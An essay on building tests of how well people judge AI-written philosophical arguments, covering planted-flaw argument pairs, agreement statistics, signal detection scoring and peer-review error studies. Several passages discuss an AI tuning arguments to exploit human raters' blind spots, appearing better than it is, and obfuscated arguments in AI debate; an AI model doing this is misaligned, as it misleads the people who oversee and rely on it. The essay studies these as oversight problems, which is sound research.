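# Testing how well people evaluate AI-generated philosophical reasoning

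## Why test the reader, and what is missing without an answer key

Philosophers give arguments and answer objections on questions such as what people owe one another, whether humans have free will and which beings are conscious. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write such arguments on request. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the ethics blogger Bentham's Bulldog (the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought) puts their answers somewhere below the level of doctoral students and above that of most undergraduates. Anyone who asks an AI for a philosophical argument has to judge how good it is.

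A test of how well readers evaluate AI-generated philosophical reasoning would measure the readers and use the AI only as a source of material. Most tests of judgement rely on an answer key, a list of correct answers fixed independently of the people taking the test, but philosophy has very few of these. No established test of this ability appears to exist, so the evidence on how to build one comes from studies of its components.

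### Conceptual questions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Its main examples are ethics, free will and consciousness. Whether a given chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because experiments bear on it, and neither is whether a fast method for factoring large numbers exists. Many subjects include both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. In voting theory, what properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual question, while whether a given set of axioms contradicts itself is a mathematical one. A tester could therefore write an answer key for the mathematical part of an argument about voting, but not for the conceptual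 part.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for many years on AI safety and the nature of philosophy, contrasts philosophy with mathematics in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). A mathematical proof ends a debate, perhaps after a few more rounds of finding and repairing flaws, but there may be no fixed number of rounds that settles a philosophical debate. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can go back and edit its earlier output. The computer may eventually stop editing and leave the right answer, but an observer can never tell whether the current output is final. Nor can an observer tell whether expert opinion on a conceptual question is final, because the next good objection may overturn it.

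Cooper and colleagues use utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, to illustrate how people can judge arguments even when the conclusions stay open. Suppose Alice proposes the theory and Bob considers two replies. He could point to trolley problems, cases in which most people's moral reactions depend on more than the number of lives saved, or he could point out that the theory has problems when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Someone who has no idea whether utilitarianism is true can still assess these replies. Both are sensible if Alice has not addressed them. The trolley reply challenges a more central part of the theory, but it will always rest on an appeal to intuition. The infinity reply is easier to make rigorous, but it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice restricts her claim to finite cases.

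The judgements in the example also depend on what Alice has already said, and they are easier to make one aspect at a time (how central the objection is, how solid it is). Cooper and colleagues, who went on to build a dataset of expert-rated arguments, concede that the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions is hard to justify theoretically. As evidence for it, they point out that philosophers have settled few of the big debates, while both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and that textbooks concentrate on arguments. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because two philosophers can agree that an argument deserves a chapter and still disagree completely about whether it works.

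### What a reader has to be able to do

"Evaluating philosophy" covers several abilities, and a reader may have some without the others. One is finding errors, such as a step that does not follow, a false premise, or a word that changes meaning halfway through. This is the ability most like checking a proof. Another is judging how much an objection matters, since a correct objection can do little damage. For example, Bob's point about infinity can be correct but matter little if Alice only cares about finite cases. A student trained in logic might catch every invalid step in an essay but treat each one as fatal, even those the author could fix in a sentence.

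Comparing arguments means saying which of two is better, often when one is more rigorous and the other addresses a more important point. A reader may be able to do this without being able to rate either argument on an absolute scale. Finally, readers need to recognize when they cannot tell. Dai observes that people can sometimes notice that a question is unfamiliar and feel confused, where a machine-learning system would extrapolate with confidence. A test that scores only verdicts gives no credit for this, so a confident guesser may score higher than a careful reader who admits to being unsure.

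Dai's account divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in light of past arguments. If that is right, a reader's standards change as they read, and someone taking a long test may not judge the last argument the way they judged the first.

### Do people recognise better philosophy than they can write?

Interest in the reader's ability comes partly from a disagreement about whether humans can supervise AI philosophy at all. Bentham's Bulldog holds that people can generally recognise philosophy better than their own. It is easier to see that the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit was doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. This view underlies a proposal called the escalating ladder. Human philosophers would grade AIs on philosophical competence, and developers would modify the AIs until they were somewhat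 better than most human philosophers. Those AIs would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it, each at the limit of what it can assess.

The graders are supposed to reward the quality of the reasoning, not agreement with their own views, although a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, would still be evidence that the reasoning went wrong. Developers could also train several lines of AIs and place more trust in the answers they converge on.

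Bentham's Bulldog is open about how this could fail. The best possible Kantian might be neither better nor worse than the best possible utilitarian, in which case the ladder could climb in several directions and never converge on the truth. There may also be a level above which recognising good philosophy is no easier than producing it. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. The bottom rung matters most for present purposes, because it is the only one where humans do the grading. If the philosophers there reward the wrong thing, say fluency, every later grader inherits the mistake. (A different plan, due to Carl Shulman, would choose AIs by their record on checkable questions and so ask less of human graders.)

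Dai takes the opposite view of human readers. In a forum exchange about whether language models will be good at philosophy, Dai wrote that humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often cannot recognise good philosophy, citing the popularity of "two-boxing" among professional philosophers. Two-boxing is an answer to Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take a second box that visibly holds a thousand dollars. Two-boxers take both because they reason that nothing they do now can change what is in the closed box. One-boxers take only the closed box and on average end up with much more money.

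*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (Dai, 2024) makes the same point by comparing philosophy with image generation. Image generators of the time were bad at drawing hands, but anyone could see a sixth finger, so developers got quick feedback on their progress, which philosophy doesn't offer. In the comments on the post, Dai adds that AIs might seem to get better at philosophy while improving less than they appear to, or not at all, and that many more people would then trust them. Elsewhere Dai warns that AI could even slow philosophy down, because it is better at coming up with plausible ideas.

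How much philosophy differs from other fields also matters. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) summarises the philosopher's view that philosophy is a science whose methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those differ from one another. If he is right, what researchers know about how well scientists referee each other's work should apply fairly directly to philosophy. The post itself, however, tentatively sides with Dai.

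Neither camp has data on readers, and the examples are weaker than they look. Readers of Parfit usually know that they are reading Parfit, so their admiration may partly reflect his reputation. Two-boxing shows that philosophers are bad judges only if it is a mistake, which two-boxers deny. The Sleeping Beauty problem raises the same difficulty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with a drug that erases her memory of the first waking, and each time ask her how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Bentham's Bulldog cites the answer "one third" as something philosophers can claim to know, while a commenter under the post about Williamson cites it as something people cling to until they end up believing absurdities. Finding out which camp is right about human readers would require a measure of their skill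 that does not take a side in such disputes from the start.

### Carlsmith's case for philosophy that humans would endorse

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives a more practical reason to care about this. Joe Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He says that philosophers, among other things, work out how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases, and that advanced AIs will have to do this constantly. Carlsmith wants them to do it in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, which he calls "human-like philosophy". The term leaves open whether there is an objectively correct way to extend a concept such as honesty, or only a human way.

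The main example is manipulation. Brainwashing clearly counts, but it is less clear whether emotional rhetoric does, and an AI that can predict people's reactions in detail will face far stranger cases. Often it will not be able to ask people whether something is manipulation, because the situation may be too complicated for a human to follow or there may be no time. The wording of the question may also determine the answer, so choosing how to ask is already a choice about whether to manipulate. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of human-like philosophy and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. The essay also limits the concern, since people don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI that lies about its motives is misbehaving.

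Carlsmith's view of evaluation falls between those of the two camps. Like Bentham's Bulldog, Carlsmith wants to use the gap between producing philosophy and judging it, by having the best human judges assess reasoning they could not have written. But Carlsmith also allows that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other fields where evidence is scarce. Evaluators can grade a forecaster's shorter-range predictions while they wait for the long-range ones to resolve. In philosophy, and especially in ethics, that kind of feedback never arrives, and a consensus, if one forms, may still be wrong.

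In a reply to *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai writes that human evaluations do not seem safe under superhuman optimisation. If an AI searches a vast number of possible arguments for those that people rate highly, it will find some good arguments and some that exploit the raters' blind spots. A reader who does well on essays by students and professors may therefore do badly on essays that an AI has tuned to please, and a test that includes only human-written essays would miss this. Dai also points out that philosophers disagree so much that a good part of human philosophy must be wrong, which is a problem for any test that uses philosophers as the standard.

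### Measuring without a key

Without an answer key, a tester cannot score readers by counting correct answers. If two readers disagree about an argument, the tester cannot tell which of them is mistaken, or whether the argument is a bad test item. The tester can only examine how judgements relate to one another, and psychological measurement has a few standard terms for these relationships.

A test is reliable if readers get similar scores when they retake it or take a second version with different arguments of the same kind. It is valid to the degree that it measures what its makers say it measures. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, if readers consistently prefer confident prose, their scores will be stable from month to month but will be weak evidence of how well they grasp the reasoning. Testers in many fields establish validity by comparing scores with the right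 answers or with later success, but neither is directly available for conceptual questions. Carlsmith's argument also makes it unclear what the scores should track, since the truth about an ethical question may differ from what humans would endorse on reflection.

Correlation, usually written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Suppose an expert scores four arguments 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a reader scores them 40, 50, 60 and 70. The correlation is exactly 1, although the two agree on only one score. Correlation isn't affected by how harshly people score or how widely they spread their scores. This makes it useful if the tester only wants to know whether the reader puts arguments in the right order, but misleading if the scores themselves matter.

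For verdicts such as "flawed" and "sound" the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960. It corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck. Suppose that two judges read the same 100 arguments:

| | Judge B: flawed | Judge B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: flawed | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Judge A: sound | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

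They agree on 15 + 60 = 75 arguments, so the observed agreement p₀ is 0.75. But A says "flawed" 25% of the time and B 30% of the time. If they handed out those verdicts at random, they would both say "flawed" in 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 of cases and both say "sound" in 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, which makes a chance agreement pₑ of 0.60. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the judges actually fill:

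κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Kappa depends on how often the judges use each verdict. If both had called half of the arguments flawed, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures only agreement, so two judges with the same biases can score 1 even when their verdicts are wrong.

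Four designs could each partly replace an answer key. In a planted-flaw test, the test makers put an error into an argument, so they know where it is, and check whether the reader finds it. In a comparison with an expert panel, specialists rate the arguments, and their ratings, called reference ratings, are used in place of a key. In a prediction test, the reader forecasts what experts will think later, for example after further debate, and the tester waits to find out. In a blinded ranking, the reader ranks arguments by quality without knowing who or what wrote them.

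## Building arguments with planted flaws

A planted flaw gives the tester one known error to score readers against, even when nobody knows whether the argument's conclusion is true. A reader who points to the altered sentence and explains the problem has judged that part of the argument correctly, whatever they believe about free will or utilitarianism.

Nobody seems to have published a set of philosophical arguments built this way. The closest examples are two collections that researchers made for testing AI systems. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long answers and arguments, with experts' notes on their errors. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban (a constructed language), with a little law, but no philosophy. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) contains 713 machine-learning papers, each with one error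 that an AI model inserted and that was meant to undermine a main claim. Both teams ran into problems that anyone making a philosophy test would also face.

### Making a matched pair

The tester starts with an AI-written argument, preferably one short enough for experts to check sentence by sentence. Before the tester plants any flaws, the experts look for existing ones, because a reader who finds a real mistake that they missed will appear to have failed. Xi and colleagues reduced this risk by using only papers that a leading conference had accepted after peer review. A new AI-written argument has not been reviewed, so the experts have to do all the screening themselves.

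For the part of *FindTheFlaws* that covers law, surgery and Lojban grammar, at least two specialists independently checked every sentence of 452 AI-written arguments and noted any that seemed illogical, untrue or misleading. In surgery and Lojban, a sentence counted as correct if neither specialist objected, flawed if both did, and ambiguous if they disagreed. Someone building a philosophy test could vet arguments by the same rule, then rewrite or cut every sentence that drew an objection.

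Vetting is slow, and experts miss things. Recchia and colleagues had clinicians work on 319 medical questions, most of them chosen because an AI had got them wrong. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, and on 97 of them neither of the two clinicians chose the answer in the official key. What vetters know about the material can also affect their judgments. Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the AI did badly on these questions. The one clinician who worked on the whole set agreed with the AI 69% of the time before this and 58% afterwards, although the rest of the group's agreement rate hardly changed. The tester should at least tell every vetter the same thing about the material.

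Next, someone inserts a single flaw. It has to damage the argument's main claim, since readers can reasonably ignore a slip that changes nothing. Xi and colleagues had an AI list each paper's main claims and then alter the text to undermine one of them. Their early instructions produced superficial mistakes, so they added that the error had to be conceptual, fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the text alone. Recchia and colleagues had an AI draft misleading solutions to difficult science questions, and experts, most with doctorates, revised 165 of the 198 drafts. The experts were supposed to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access, while leaving one clear first error that other specialists would agree on.

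The tester keeps the vetted original as the clean twin. Without clean twins, a reader could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. Each reader sees only one version of an argument, because anyone who saw both could find the flaw by comparing them. A second group of experts, who had no part in writing the flaw, checks that it matters and that the twin lacks it. Ideally, they first read the flawed version without knowing where the change is. If none of them objects to the planted sentence until someone points it out, the sentence may contain a very subtle flaw or none at all.

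Matching the flawed and sound versions in length and style also takes some care. If an AI wrote the argument and a philosopher wrote the flawed sentence, readers may notice the change of voice without noticing the mistake. One solution is to have the same AI reword the sentence in both versions, so that each contains one edit.

The test should also ask readers to mark the faulty passage and explain what is wrong with it. Recchia and colleagues observe that most research on human oversight of AI measures whether judges reach the right verdict, and seldom whether they found the problem. Someone can correctly reject a flawed argument because its conclusion sounds odd, without having found the error. The test should limit how much readers can mark, because otherwise they could highlight the whole text. Xi and colleagues allowed each AI model ten passages per paper and capped their length. For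 a one-page argument, one or two passages would be enough.

### Six kinds of flaw

A test that used the same trick every time would teach readers to look for that trick. The tester therefore needs several kinds of flaw, and these six are easy to plant in philosophical writing:

| Flaw | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Whenever I act, I act on my own desires. Acting on your own desires is selfish. So everything I do is selfish. | "My own desires" first means desires that I have, and then desires for my own benefit. |
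| Quantifier shift | Every action aims at some good. So there is one good at which all actions aim. | Different actions may aim at different goods. |
| Circularity | We can trust our moral intuitions because they have usually been right. We know they were right because those answers still seem correct when we think about them again. | The only evidence for the intuitions is more intuition. |
| Suppressed premise | The past and the laws of nature determine everything we do, so we could never have acted otherwise. So nobody is responsible for anything. | The argument assumes that responsibility requires the ability to act otherwise, which many philosophers deny. |
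| Misreported opponent | Utilitarians say that each of us should pursue our own happiness, so they cannot explain why we should help strangers. | Utilitarians count everyone's happiness. |
| Conclusion stronger than the premises | Societies disagree about morality, and nobody has found a way to settle the disagreements. So there are no moral facts. | There could be moral facts that nobody knows how to establish. |

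Logical notation makes the quantifier shift easy to see. The premise is ∀a∃g A(a, g), meaning that for every action a there is a good g such that a aims at g. The conclusion is ∃g∀a A(a, g), meaning that there is a good g such that every action a aims at g. The two statements differ only in the order of their quantifiers. The conclusion implies the premise, but not the other way round.

A suppressed premise is harder to define, because nearly every argument has unstated premises. It makes sense to count one as a flaw only if the argument needs it and informed opponents reject it.

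The list leaves out simple false premises because in philosophy people often disagree about the premises themselves. An answer key that marked a disputed premise as false would reward readers who share the testers' views. Misreporting an opponent's position is a safer flaw to plant, because the testers can check it against what the opponent wrote.

### A worked pair

Suppose an AI has written the following argument about promises to the dead, and the vetters have passed it:

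> Before Sam died, he gave Ruth his letters, and she promised never to publish them. She is now thinking of publishing them. Some people would say that this cannot wrong Sam, because nothing she does can distress him any more. But we can wrong people without distressing them. If a friend secretly reads your diary and you never find out, the friend has still wronged you. So Sam's feeling no distress does not show that publishing the letters would not wrong him.

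The flawed twin has a different last sentence:

> Before Sam died, he gave Ruth his letters, and she promised never to publish them. Ruth is now thinking of publishing them. Some people would say that she cannot wrong Sam by doing so, because nothing she does can distress him any more. But we can wrong people without distressing them. If a friend secretly reads your diary and you never find out, the friend has still wronged you. So publishing the letters would wrong Sam, even though it cannot distress him.

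The two endings have the same number of words. The clean version concludes only that one reason for thinking Ruth would not wrong Sam fails, and the diary counterexample is enough to show that. The flawed version concludes that she *would* wrong him. That conclusion also requires ruling out other reasons for doubt, including the obvious one that perhaps nobody can wrong a person who no longer exists. The diary example does not help with that, because the diary's owner is alive.

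This is a conclusion stronger than its premises, but a reader might equally call it a suppressed premise that we can wrong the dead in the same ways as the living. Scorers should accept both descriptions because they identify the same gap. A reader who objects that friends may read each other's diaries has raised a point about a sentence that appears in both versions, so they have not found the planted flaw.

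An expert might object that the flawed version is an argument from analogy, which never guarantees its conclusion, so its last sentence is only slightly overconfident. If several of the confirming experts said this, the tester would have to drop the pair or make the overstatement more obvious.

The tester can plant a different flaw in the same argument by replacing the diary example with the claim that we wrong the dead whenever we break our promises to them. The argument then becomes circular, because the opponent denies exactly that claim. Varying the flaws also helps because readers who work through many pairs like the first one may notice that the cautious conclusions are always the sound ones. A good test therefore needs some bold conclusions that the premises support and some cautious ones that they don't.

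### How often people catch planted errors

The best-known experiments took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. In a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody commented on more than five, according to the abstract in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). The trial was mainly meant to test whether hiding the authors' names from reviewers or making reviewers sign their reports helps. Neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses reviewers noticed.

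*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a later trial that tested training for reviewers. The researchers took three published reports of medical trials, disguised their origin, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. Between the first and second papers, some reviewers attended a one-day course, some received a self-study package and some received neither. A further analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reports that reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

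Training improved error detection for a while. On the second paper, the two trained groups found about three major errors on average and the untrained group found 2.13, but about six months after the training the groups no longer clearly differed. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, also concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

In *Peer review*, Smith (2006), who edited the BMJ during this period, presents these low rates as evidence against peer review. But the rates may understate what the reviewers could do. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who had reviewed what seems to be the paper with eight weaknesses, recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* listing three fatal flaws and offering a closer look, which the editors never requested. Schroter and colleagues also acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped once they had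 found enough errors to justify rejecting a paper. Smith answered that most reviewers still miss most errors. The counts fit that claim, but they don't distinguish reviewers who missed an error from those who didn't bother to mention it. Planting one flaw per argument largely avoids this problem, because a reader who stops after the first serious error has finished the task.

The training trial also produced good evidence for planted flaws as a measuring tool, because it showed that judges find it easier to agree on whether a reviewer caught a known error than on how good the review is. Two researchers independently counted the planted errors that each review mentioned, and their counts had an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91. When two editors rated the overall quality of the same reviews, the correlation was 0.65.

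How many errors people catch depends a lot on which errors they are. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper caught it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. A test of philosophical reasoning would therefore need several examples of each kind of flaw, because a single easy one could make a group of readers look skilled.

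Some reviewers searched the literature and traced the disguised papers to the published originals. They then either assumed that the work must be good or suspected tampering and read more closely. An unpublished AI-written argument has no original to find, although readers could ask another AI to check it.

All of these figures come from medicine, where reviewers can check a paper against accepted rules for running a trial. Philosophy has fewer such rules, which might make flaws harder to catch. But a reader looking for one flaw in a one-page argument has much less to search than a reviewer looking for fourteen in a trial report. Nobody can predict the detection rate for philosophical arguments from these experiments, so a tester would have to try the items on readers first.

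### Unplanned and disputed flaws

The version of an argument without a planted flaw may still contain other flaws. For their programming problems, Recchia and colleagues had an AI write arguments for and against each proposed solution. Annotators found faults in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict, and the researchers left those 323 out of their main analyses. Treating them as examples of sound reasoning would have penalised readers who were attentive enough to notice the faults.

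Careful vetting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) had studied a published paper at length and listed 37 places where it contradicted itself. When they gave it to 260 readers, the readers found two more. The sensible response is to let readers report any flaw they see, have experts check the reports, and give credit for the correct ones. In philosophy this process may never end, because a "clean" argument is one in which nobody has found a flaw yet, as Wei Dai's point about philosophical debates suggests.

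Experts may also disagree about whether a planted flaw is really a flaw. When human judges checked a sample of the errors in *FLAWS*, they accepted 90% of those inserted by one AI model and 97% of those inserted by another. The rest only restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation already implicit in the paper. Cole and colleagues had to drop most cases of one type of error from their analysis after their own peer reviewers pointed out that it did not fit the definition of a discrepancy. They also say they cannot agree on which discrepancies are the most serious.

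Experts can also disagree about the rules themselves. One of the two Lojban experts objected to 18 of the 48 questions because they thought neither answer was grammatical. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking the relevant rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. Even though law, surgery and Lojban have textbooks and official answers, between 16% and 23% of the sentences in each field's arguments were classed as ambiguous.

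Philosophers have such disputes about their most famous texts. Scholars still debate whether Aristotle commits the quantifier shift in the table above at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, or whether a more charitable reading avoids the error. The tester can drop every item on which the confirming experts disagree, but this changes what the test measures, because it is likely to remove errors about the weight of an objection and leave errors of logical form.

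### Planted flaws and natural ones

Inserted errors are often too easy to find. Xi and colleagues discarded errors that the AI that wrote them judged too obvious, and then any that a fresh copy of it could find after being told that the paper contained one. This left 39% of the errors from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5, though a few had been dropped for technical reasons. They then tested five models in 2025 on the final collection. The best, GPT-5, located 39% of the errors when it could name ten passages and 19% when it could name three. Because one AI had already missed these errors, the scores are a poor guide to how often AI systems catch errors in general. Newer models have also since overtaken the ones tested.

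A philosophy tester could filter items in the same way, but what is hard for an AI may be easy for a person, or vice versa, so it would be better to try the items on human readers. Even then, a planted flaw may fit awkwardly with the sentences around it, because they came from a version without the mistake. When authors make a mistake of their own, they usually build on it, so the surrounding text supports it.

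Cole and colleagues studied natural discrepancies, and readers missed 95% of them. Six in ten readers found none. The BMJ's reviewers missed roughly 70% to 75% of planted errors, but the difference is weak evidence that natural errors are harder to find. Half of Cole's readers were medical students, and the task was to find mismatched numbers in tables, not weaknesses of method. Only 30% of the readers said afterwards that they had searched both of the main tables for discrepancies, although the researchers had asked them to examine the tables and figures.

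A tester can partly avoid the question by mixing in natural flaws. Two of the five datasets in *FindTheFlaws* (the medical questions and the arguments on law, surgery and Lojban) contain errors that AI models made without being told to, and that experts marked afterwards. This takes more work, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are, but it tests readers on mistakes that AI systems actually make. It still leaves out the case that worries Dai, in which an AI has searched for the error human readers are least likely to notice.

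### Failings with no fixed place in the text

Some of the worst flaws in philosophical arguments are omissions. A tester can plant one by deleting the author's reply to a well-known objection. But every argument leaves out many considerations, and a reader who names a different omission may have found a more important one. Xi and colleagues required every error to be detectable from the text alone, which makes scoring possible but excludes most omissions.

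Bad framing is harder still. The argument about Sam's letters assumes that the question is whether Ruth would wrong *Sam*. Someone might reply that the question should be about the harm to his family, or about what Ruth's willingness to break her word shows about her. This could be the best criticism anyone makes of the argument, but it applies equally to the flawed version and its twin, and the mistake isn't in any particular sentence of either. Greenhalgh similarly complained that the BMJ's experiments treated reviewing as a technical job of spotting errors, when much of it is interpretation and judgement. Smith replied that some of the planted errors did concern interpretation. Testers can plant errors of that kind, but they should expect more disputes about them.

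A long argument can also fail without an error in any one step. Suppose an argument has twenty independent steps, and a careful reader is right to give each a 97% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so the argument gives little reason to accept a conclusion that needs all twenty, even though the reader has no good objection to any particular step. A word can also drift in meaning so gradually that no two neighbouring paragraphs use it differently. The tester can plant a drift like this and record the two distant passages that conflict. Similarly, when a change in one part of a paper made a statement elsewhere false, Xi and colleagues counted every affected passage as a correct answer.

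Researchers who study debate between AI systems, in which two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a judge, call a more serious version of this the obfuscated-arguments problem. One debater gives a long, complicated argument for a false claim. The honest opponent may be confident that the argument contains a mistake but unable to locate it, and the judge cannot tell this apart from a case in which the argument is sound and the opponent is unwilling to concede. Recchia and colleagues, who credit the problem to 2020 work by Barnes and others, list it among the pressures that could push debaters towards questionable reasoning on harder questions. It is still unclear how often this happens in practice and whether better debate rules could prevent it.

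A planted-flaw test cannot include an argument whose flaw nobody can find, because the people who make the test always know where the flaw is. In fields with known answers, testers can include such arguments by scoring readers on their verdicts alone. Recchia and colleagues had AI models argue for both answers to questions in law, surgery and Lojban, so one argument in each pair defended the wrong answer, whether or not anyone could find the faulty step. This method doesn't work for conceptual questions, because nobody can say which of the two arguments defends the wrong answer.

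## Scoring flaw detection apart from suspicion and prior belief

The score for a planted-flaw test has to count both the flaws a reader catches and the reader's objections to the clean twins. If it counted only the flaws caught, a reader who objects to everything would get full marks.

Signal detection theory is a standard method in psychology for separating skill from suspicion. It assumes that every argument arouses some suspicion in the reader, and that flawed arguments arouse more on average than sound ones, though the two groups overlap. The reader calls an argument flawed when their suspicion passes a threshold. Skill is how far apart flawed and sound arguments are in the suspicion they arouse in that reader. It doesn't depend on where the reader sets the threshold, so a very suspicious person may have little skill.

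The tester estimates both from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of flawed arguments that the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of clean arguments that the reader flags. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is 0 for readers who flag flawed and clean arguments equally often, and rises with their ability to tell the two apart. Response bias, c, is negative for readers who object readily and positive for those who are reluctant to object.

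Suppose two readers each judge 20 flawed and 20 clean arguments:

| | Flawed, flagged | Clean, flagged | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 16 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.84 | −0.25 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Reader B | 12 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

A catches four more flaws than B but also objects to four times as many sound arguments. By this measure, B is better at telling flawed arguments from sound ones and is more reluctant to object.

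A reader who flags all 40 arguments has H = F = 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total, which makes both rates 20.5/21. This reader's d′ is then 0 and their c is about −1.98, which correctly describes someone who objects to everything.

Forty arguments are too few to rank A and B with any confidence. Their d′ values differ by 0.44, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.64. For a gap of this size to reach two standard errors, the test would need roughly 170 arguments of each kind, which is more than most people will read carefully. A short test can compare groups or identify very good and very bad readers, but it will often rank two similar readers in the wrong order.

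### Confidence ratings

The formula for d′ also assumes that suspicion varies as much among flawed arguments as among clean ones. That may well be false here, since some planted flaws are glaring and others are subtle. Suppose suspicion has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for clean arguments, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for flawed ones. A reader with a threshold of 1 flags 63% of the flawed arguments and 16% of the clean ones, which gives a d′ of 1.33. If the same reader lowers the threshold to 0, they flag 84% and 50%, and their d′ falls to 1.00 even though their ability to detect flaws hasn't changed.

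The tester can get round this by asking how confident readers are. Here is one way that B's 40 verdicts might break down:

| B's rating | Flawed arguments | Clean arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Surely flawed | 7 | 1 |
| Probably flawed | 5 | 1 |
| Probably sound | 5 | 6 |
| Surely sound | 3 | 12 |

The first two rows are B's 12 hits and 2 false alarms from before. If B had also flagged every argument they rated "probably sound", they would have caught 17 flaws with 8 false alarms. A caught 16 with the same number of false alarms. So when both are equally ready to object, B catches only one more flaw than A, a much smaller lead than you would expect from the d′ values.

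Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the probability that the reader finds a randomly chosen flawed argument more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. For B it is about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calculating the area requires no assumption about how widely suspicion varies. Ratings also let careful readers record that they were unsure.

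### Credit for finding the right flaw

A reader can flag a flawed argument for a bad reason and still score a hit. This matters for the comparison between A and B, because their verdicts also fit a different model, on which B is the weaker reader. Suppose readers either find the planted flaw or see nothing wrong, and when they see nothing wrong they flag the argument anyway, as often as they flag clean ones. If p is the share of flaws a reader really finds, then H = p + (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

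p = (H − F) / (1 − F)

This gives 0.67 for A and 0.56 for B. A found about 13 of the 20 flaws and guessed three more, while B found about 11 and guessed one more.

The passages that readers mark can help settle which model is right, since the verdicts alone cannot. If A marks the planted flaw in 13 arguments and B in 11, A is better at finding flaws and B is better at accepting sound arguments. If A marks it in only nine, many of A's hits came from general suspicion.

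Readers can also locate a flaw by luck. Conclusions attract objections, and a reader who always marks the last sentence will sometimes be right. The tester can check for this with the clean twins. In the pair about Sam's letters, the flaw is in the last sentence, so the check is to count how often readers of the clean version also mark that sentence. A hit is a correctly marked planted flaw, a false alarm is a mark on the matching passage of a clean argument, and each reader's d′ is calculated with the same formula as before. A mark that exposes a real flaw the vetters missed should not count as a false alarm.

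Someone who does not know the readers' other scores should grade their explanations of the flaw separately. A simple scheme would give one point for identifying the right passage and another for giving a reason that would persuade an expert. It is best to report these points alongside d′ rather than combine them with it, since a reader may sense that an argument is wrong well before they can say why.

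### Welcome and unwelcome conclusions

Readers may also object to an argument because they dislike its conclusion. Suppose every flawed argument in a test concludes that there are no moral facts and every clean one concludes that there are. A convinced moral realist could get a perfect score without following any of the reasoning.

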